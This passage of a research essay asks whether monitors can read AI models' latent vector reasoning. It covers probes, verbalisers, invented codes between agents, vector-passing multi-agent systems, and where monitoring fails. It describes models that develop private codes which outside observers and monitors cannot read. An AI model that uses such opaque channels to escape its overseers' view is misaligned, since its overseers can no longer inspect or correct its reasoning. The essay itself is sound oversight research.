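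The comparison gives the probe a slight advantage, because it was trained on labelled examples of this distinction, while the verbaliser had to mention it unprompted. But a monitor would want a verbaliser precisely to mention things unprompted, since researchers who already know what to look for and have labelled examples can train a probe. The hint test shows that a fluent explanation can omit the most important fact even when the activation contains it, so a monitor can't assume that a fact is absent because the explanation doesn't mention it.

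### Applying activation readers to latent states

Anthropic and Denamganaï both tested verbalisers on ordinary activations, which a model computes while it reads or writes text, and not on latent reasoning. Of the three readers, only the logit lens was tested on latent states in the studies covered here, and it worked much better on arithmetic than on everyday questions.

A verbaliser would be easy to connect to a model like Coconut, since both insert a hidden state where a word's vector would normally go. Training it would be harder, because the warm start relies on summaries of the text before an activation, and in Coconut the only text before a latent state is the question. For the egg problem, the verbaliser might learn to write that someone is counting eggs in boxes. That would be true and could be enough for a fairly good reconstruction, but it would not show whether the model had reached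 36. Audrey Anurin, whose work Denamganaï cites, found that the published verbalisers already largely summarise their input.

SIM-CoT is a better starting point because it pairs each latent state with a written step. A developer could use those steps in place of the summaries, then test the result as Denamganaï did, by asking a monitor to choose between "the model has calculated 36" and "the model has calculated 48". A capable monitor would know from the question that 36 is correct, so the test would need to include problems the model gets wrong. To label those cases, researchers would need to find out what the model had actually calculated, for example by changing the state and checking that the answer changed to match.

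## Does the comparison with invented languages hold?

Using experiments on invented codes to predict latent reasoning is an argument from analogy, with three premises:

1. If only success at a task shapes a code, outsiders cannot read it unless something else forces it to be readable.
2. Developers train latent states mainly for task success.
3. The differences between small cooperating agents and a large language model do not cancel the effect.

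If all three are true, monitors will find latent reasoning hard to read unless developers design it to be readable. "Hard to read" could mean that no method recovers anything useful from the latent states. It could also mean only that nobody can understand the states by inspecting them directly, while a probe trained on labelled examples may still detect a property that researchers chose in advance.

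The egg problem shows how far apart these conclusions are. Suppose a latent state has two entries, 36 for the eggs in the boxes and 5 for the broken ones. Another model could store their sum and difference instead, as (41, 31), if its next step undid the mixing. In general, if one layer multiplies a state *h* by an invertible table of numbers *A*, the next layer can compensate by changing its weights from *W* to *WA*⁻¹:

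(*WA*⁻¹)(*Ah*) = *Wh*

The two models give identical answers, so a reward for correct answers cannot favour either. Someone inspecting the second state would see 41 and 31, not 36. But a linear probe could easily learn to recover 36, because that number is half the sum of the two entries.

### Structure without readability

Some invented codes had parts that people could name, usually because researchers had added a pressure such as a tiny vocabulary, several senders or a series of new receivers. But some structure appeared without such pressure. In Li and Bowling's experiment, even senders that kept the same partner throughout developed codes that were much more regular than shuffled ones.

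The first premise is therefore too strong. A code that succeeds at its task can still have structure, and a simple task can leave so few useful distinctions that people can guess them. The experiments support the weaker claim that success does not guarantee readability. Even a perfectly regular code is unreadable to someone who has no examples to compare it with.

That also changes the argument's conclusion. The argument gives a developer no reason to assume that latent states will be readable, but it does not imply that every one will be hard to read.

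### What latent states learn from

The second premise only partly describes existing latent reasoning models. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all learn from written solutions as well as correct answers.

*Pretraining LLM with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a model that learns from ordinary text instead. Before predicting each word, the model produces a hidden state and uses it as input for the prediction. A version with 1.4 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens, outperformed a standard model that had twice as many weights and took the same amount of compute to run.

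When a model is trained to predict human text, the extra state is useful only if it helps predict that text, so its content probably relates to the text. But the training error does not determine how the state stores that content. If the next word is "31", a state of (36, 5) can predict it as well as a state of (41, 31), which holds the sum and difference of the same two numbers.

The full-bandwidth transformer is more closely tied to language because it draws each written word from the same hidden state that it passes on. Redwood Research thinks the order of training matters. If a model learns to imitate text while gradients also pass through its latent states, the pressure to predict text keeps its words meaningful. Redwood would therefore still count the full-bandwidth transformer's written output as rooted in natural language, but not the vectors it passes on. If gradients pass through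 the latent states only after the model has learned to write, as in Coconut, no similar pressure keeps its words meaningful.

The premise would become more accurate if a developer trained any of these models at length on correct answers alone, but that is a forecast. The forum post *What is neuralese?* notes that no publicly available model is known to reason this way.

### Agents that already know English

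The main differences between invented codes and latent reasoning are training on human text, the number of networks involved, the width of the channel, the use of gradients, and scale. Training on human text is the most obvious reason to doubt the comparison, because a language model has learned associations between words and most of the things it reasons about, while Lazaridou's agents started with no words.

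*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents already able to communicate in English would keep doing so. The agents were existing models that can process text and images. A sender described one of ten images, and a receiver had to pick it out. The images were flags, photographs or computer-generated arrangements of simple objects.

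When the sender could use ordinary language but was limited to one word, OpenAI's GPT-4o often invented one, such as "Surfdog" or "Laptopcat". It did this in 14 per cent of its descriptions of photographs and 64 per cent of its descriptions of the simple objects. With two words allowed, it almost stopped inventing them. Qwen2-VL never invented any, so a tight limit does not have this effect on every model.

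The researchers then told senders to invent a concise language for the images. With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o agents picked the right flag 89 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent in ordinary language. The invented language also improved accuracy for photographs at every length tested. When receivers did not know about the invented language, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points on flags and 30 to 40 on the simple objects.

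The dictionaries explain much of this efficiency. They had about 9 to 13 entries on average for ten images, so many words were little more than names for individual pictures. The agents in Kottur and colleagues' game did something similar when they had 64 symbols. But some words were defined using other words. One dictionary defined "snarp" as a "zorp" (a matte cylinder) close to a "plok" (a small cube).

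Fifteen people also tried to pick out artificial flags from GPT-4o's descriptions. Neither they nor the models in this test had seen the dictionary.

| Who chose the flag | Ordinary language, five words | Invented language, one word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93% | 48% |
| People | 85% | 43% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

Some of the drop must come from having one word instead of five. But brevity does not explain why GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL were almost equal with ordinary descriptions and 23 points apart with invented ones. GPT-4o may have been better at interpreting words invented by another copy of itself. People still did far better than chance, probably because many of the new words were built from English ones.

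When told to, the models could also produce messages that outside observers found hard to understand.

Carmeli and colleagues gave the models instructions but did not train them on the game, so their results show that a model that knows English can still use a private code, not that rewards would lead it to develop one. Training on human text makes latent reasoning easier to read than the analogy predicts, because it gives both the model and the monitor familiar associations. How long that advantage lasts depends on how strongly later training weakens those associations.

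### One network writes and reads

Two agents in a signalling game have to develop a code that both can use, whereas in Coconut the same network writes each latent state and reads it at the next step. The network never has to communicate with a new partner, so it lacks the pressure that made codes more regular in Li and Bowling's experiment. In that respect, latent states could be harder to understand than the agents' messages.

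The shared network also makes some private codes harder to develop. The layers that read a latent state also read ordinary words. If they changed to undo the mixing in (41, 31), they would scramble the words. The model could avoid this by changing its word vectors to match, but the vocabulary readout uses those same vectors, so it could change with them and still work.

This restriction is not absolute, because a large network can learn to treat latent states differently from words. But it creates some pressure for latent states to stay close to word vectors, and that pressure is absent when separate agents invent a language.

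A developer monitoring latent reasoning may have another advantage over a spy who intercepts coded signals. The spy cannot experiment on the people who read the signals, but the developer has the complete network that reads the latent states. The developer can change a state, run the next step again and see what happens, as often as necessary. This makes it easier to find out what a state does, even if nobody can understand it by inspection.

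### Language models that exchange vectors

Some language models send vectors to one another, which puts them between the small agents and a model reasoning alone. *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls this latent communication. The sender shares an input vector, a hidden state or its cache, and the receiver uses it without first turning it into words.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, a system for planning and carrying out tasks in a simulated household.

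1. A planner writes a plan, and the program saves its top hidden state at each token.
2. A small trained network, called an adapter, rescales and transforms these vectors.
3. A second model, the actor, receives the vectors where the words of the plan would normally go.

The actor's training error has three parts:

error = task error − λ₁ × separation + λ₂ × distance from the written plan

Separation measures how much the actor's predictions change when it receives a message from another task instead of the right one. Subtracting it rewards the actor for using the message. The last term keeps the actor's predictions close to those it would make from the written plan. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much each part counts.

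These are the success rates for the version with 7 billion weights:

| What the actor receives | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's vectors | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The same plan in words | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Nothing | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Vectors from another task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Random vectors with the same average and spread | 65.7% | 64.9% |
| A written plan, with an actor trained on written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |

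The actor in the second row had learned to use vectors, so the last row is a fairer test of written communication. Vectors scored 3.4 points higher than that row on familiar tasks, but only 0.5 points higher on new ones.

Du and colleagues conclude that the actor understands the vectors. Results on familiar tasks support this, since the right message worked much better than one from another task. On new tasks, however, random vectors did almost as well, with two fewer successes over three runs of 134 tasks. Much of the benefit on new tasks may therefore come from having vectors of the usual kind in the input, whatever they contain.

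Interlat is also only loosely comparable to an invented language. The vectors in the table come from a model writing an English plan, which a monitor could read. The links to English also helped performance. Success on familiar tasks fell to 56.9 per cent when the researchers removed the term that refers to the written plan, and to 33.1 per cent when they stopped mixing ordinary word vectors into the messages during the actor's training. Developers may therefore have practical reasons to keep latent states tied to language during training.

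In Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, two models read the same question, and a trained network called a fuser adds information from one model's cache to the other's:

new cache = *C* + *F*(*C*, *S*)

Here *C* is the receiver's cache, *S* is the sender's, and *F* is the fuser. Training changes only the fuser's weights, not those of the two language models, and uses the receiver's ordinary next-word prediction error.

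When Fu and colleagues plotted the caches of two Qwen models, the caches lay far apart, but a small trained network could move one model's vectors into the region that the other used. Moving the vectors there was not enough to convey their meaning. When the researchers replaced the receiving model's cache with a translated one instead of combining the two, average accuracy was 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers.

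The combined caches worked well. These are average results over four multiple-choice tests for a receiver with 0.6 billion weights:

| Help for the receiver | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0% |
| Further training, but no partner | 41.5% |
| A written analysis from another model | 42.6% |
| The cache of an identical model | 46.4% |
| The cache of the other model | 48.0% |

Exchanging caches worked better than exchanging text, and on one test it took 0.4 seconds per question instead of 1.5. But a cache from an identical model, which has no knowledge that the receiver lacks, still produced 9.5 of the 11 points gained. So most of the improvement did not depend on passing new information from one model to another.

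### How much of the message matters

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, measured this directly in LatentMAS, a system that passes cached vectors between agents. They compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the message for the current problem, and with a message about a different problem:

total effect = (other message − no message) + (right message − other message)

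The first difference on the right-hand side measures the effect of receiving any message of the usual kind. The second measures the additional effect of content specific to this problem.

| Model and problems | Total effect | Effect of another problem's message | Extra effect of the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
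| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition maths | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

All effects are in percentage points. In the first row, the total effect is close to zero because two larger effects almost cancel out. In the last row, most of the ten-point gain remained when the message came from the wrong problem. The competition maths results come from only 60 and 40 problems, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

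*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a similar test on messages made of four vectors, changing the message while keeping the receiver's own text fixed. Tests like these should come before translation, because if a wrong message works nearly as well as the right one, a monitor may work hard to decode content that the receiver hardly uses. The same applies within a single model, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent states were often unnecessary for a model's answer.

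Redwood Research is more concerned about a large group of agents that share opaque vectors than about one model that reasons in them, because the group could do much more computation without passing through text. It also warns that once models reason deeply in vectors, developers may find it very easy to connect them through vectors too.

### The width of the channel

A hidden state has extra room, so a model doesn't have to reuse a small set of symbols. That makes readable parts less likely, but the model also doesn't have to mix quantities to save space.

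A second version of Interlat tested how much of that room a message needs. Its planner learned to send a short series of vectors without writing a plan. With eight vectors instead of the usual 400 or more, success on familiar tasks was 66.4 per cent. The useful content may therefore be small enough for researchers to isolate. But on new tasks, success with eight vectors was 60.5 per cent, slightly worse than with no message at all, so the short message may not have contained a plan useful beyond the training tasks.

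### Gradients and rewards

Redwood Research argues that passing gradients through a channel erodes its human meaning faster than rewarding sampled words does. A reward can reinforce only what the model has written. If a model would call a child a "punk" once in a million attempts, it would take a million attempts on average before training could reinforce the word.

At every update, a gradient gives a direction for adjusting each entry of a vector to improve the next step. This does not depend on such an accident, and the direction need not correspond to any word. Redwood therefore has the same objection to any method that makes small changes to a state to suit the layer that reads it.

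Redwood supports this claim with reasoning rather than an experiment. The evidence from small agents is mixed. Lee and colleagues' translators lost much of their English through rewards alone, so avoiding gradients is not enough to keep language readable. Gradients can also make a channel easier to read. Foerster's agents learned clear binary signals from gradients when the channel was noisy, and SIM-CoT uses a gradient from its decoder to make latent states easier to decode into written steps.

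How a gradient changes a channel depends on the error the developer chooses. Redwood's argument is most convincing when that error depends only on whether the result is right. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same problems, passing gradients between steps in one and using only rewards in the other, and then compare how well the original decoder still works on each.

### Why written reasoning might keep its advantage

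Two arguments, however, suggest that models' reasoning may stay close to human language. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes natural language as a strong local optimum, meaning that it is hard to improve on through small changes. Developers have huge collections of text that show people reasoning in words, but no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors. Models must also produce essays, emails and code that people can use, so a model whose concepts were far from human ones would have to translate them.

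The same post lists the growth of later training as one reason this advantage could shrink. Text matters most in the first stage of training, while later stages often reward the whole answer, whatever form the reasoning takes.

The second argument is that writing in tokens helps a model correct mistakes. *the case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* compares writing a token to passing a message through a digital telephone relay. A relay cleans up a slightly distorted signal before sending it on, and choosing a token similarly removes small errors in the hidden state. If the chosen token is wrong, the model can look back, find the mistake and try something else.

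When a model reasons in vectors, small errors in one step carry into the next. If each step enlarged an error by 5 per cent, a hundred steps would make it about 130 times larger. Long chains of latent reasoning might then become unreliable, which would give developers a reason to keep models reasoning in tokens.

Errors do not have to grow this way. The full-bandwidth transformer stayed stable through 30 rounds of feedback, although it also wrote a token at every step. Training with noise could also help, as it did for Foerster's agents.

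Both arguments are more about whether developers will adopt latent reasoning than about whether anyone could read it. Discrete tokens also don't have to be English. The post that defends tokens also suggests cutting a model's vocabulary to about 500 tokens so that it has to develop its own language. A model could keep all the benefits of error correction and still use a code that no monitor understands.

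### From small agents to large models

Most of the agents in studies of emergent communication were far smaller than the models in studies of latent reasoning. It is not clear whether this difference makes latent reasoning easier or harder to interpret. A larger model has learned more about human concepts, which could make its internal states easier to interpret. Redwood Research expects models capable of long opaque reasoning to be harder to interpret, because they may follow several lines of thought at once or rely on concepts that people do not have.

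Interlat provides a little evidence about how a model's size affects its use of a channel. Replacing the planner's message with random vectors cut success on new tasks from 57.5 to 34.3 per cent in a model with 0.5 billion weights, but hardly changed it in one with 7 billion. The larger model seems to have relied less on the message, perhaps because it could do more of the task by itself. Harder tasks might make it depend on the message again, so its results on easy tasks are a poor guide to reasoning it could not do without the channel.

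### Which conclusion the premises support

The premises don't support the claim that monitors can recover nothing from latent states. The experiments on small agents contradict it, because new receivers learned many codes that people could not read. A linear probe can recover 36 from (41, 31), and probes have detected reliance on hints in real models. The claim would need a further premise, such as that training leads a model to hide information from every decoder a monitor might use.

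The weaker form of the first premise supports the more modest claim that monitors can't rely on reading latent states at face value. This claim applies to a particular model only as far as the second premise is true of it. Simple readouts often work where training has tied latent states closely to written steps, as in school arithmetic. On everyday questions, CODI's readout gave a monitor almost no useful information, but a probe on the model's activations could still detect when the model relied on a hint.

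Latent states have some connection to words because the model is trained on human text and the same network writes and reads them, which weakens the third premise. Wide channels and gradients make it easier for a model to lose that connection. These differences could change how much a monitor can read directly, but none of them causes training for success to reward readable states.

Probes depend on known cases. The probe for hints needed examples in which researchers knew whether the model had used a hint, and it did much worse on new kinds of question. Similarly, the spy could learn the lantern code only by comparing the signals with the landings. If nobody has anticipated a plan, a monitor has no known cases of it to compare with the latent states, and training a better probe doesn't solve that problem.
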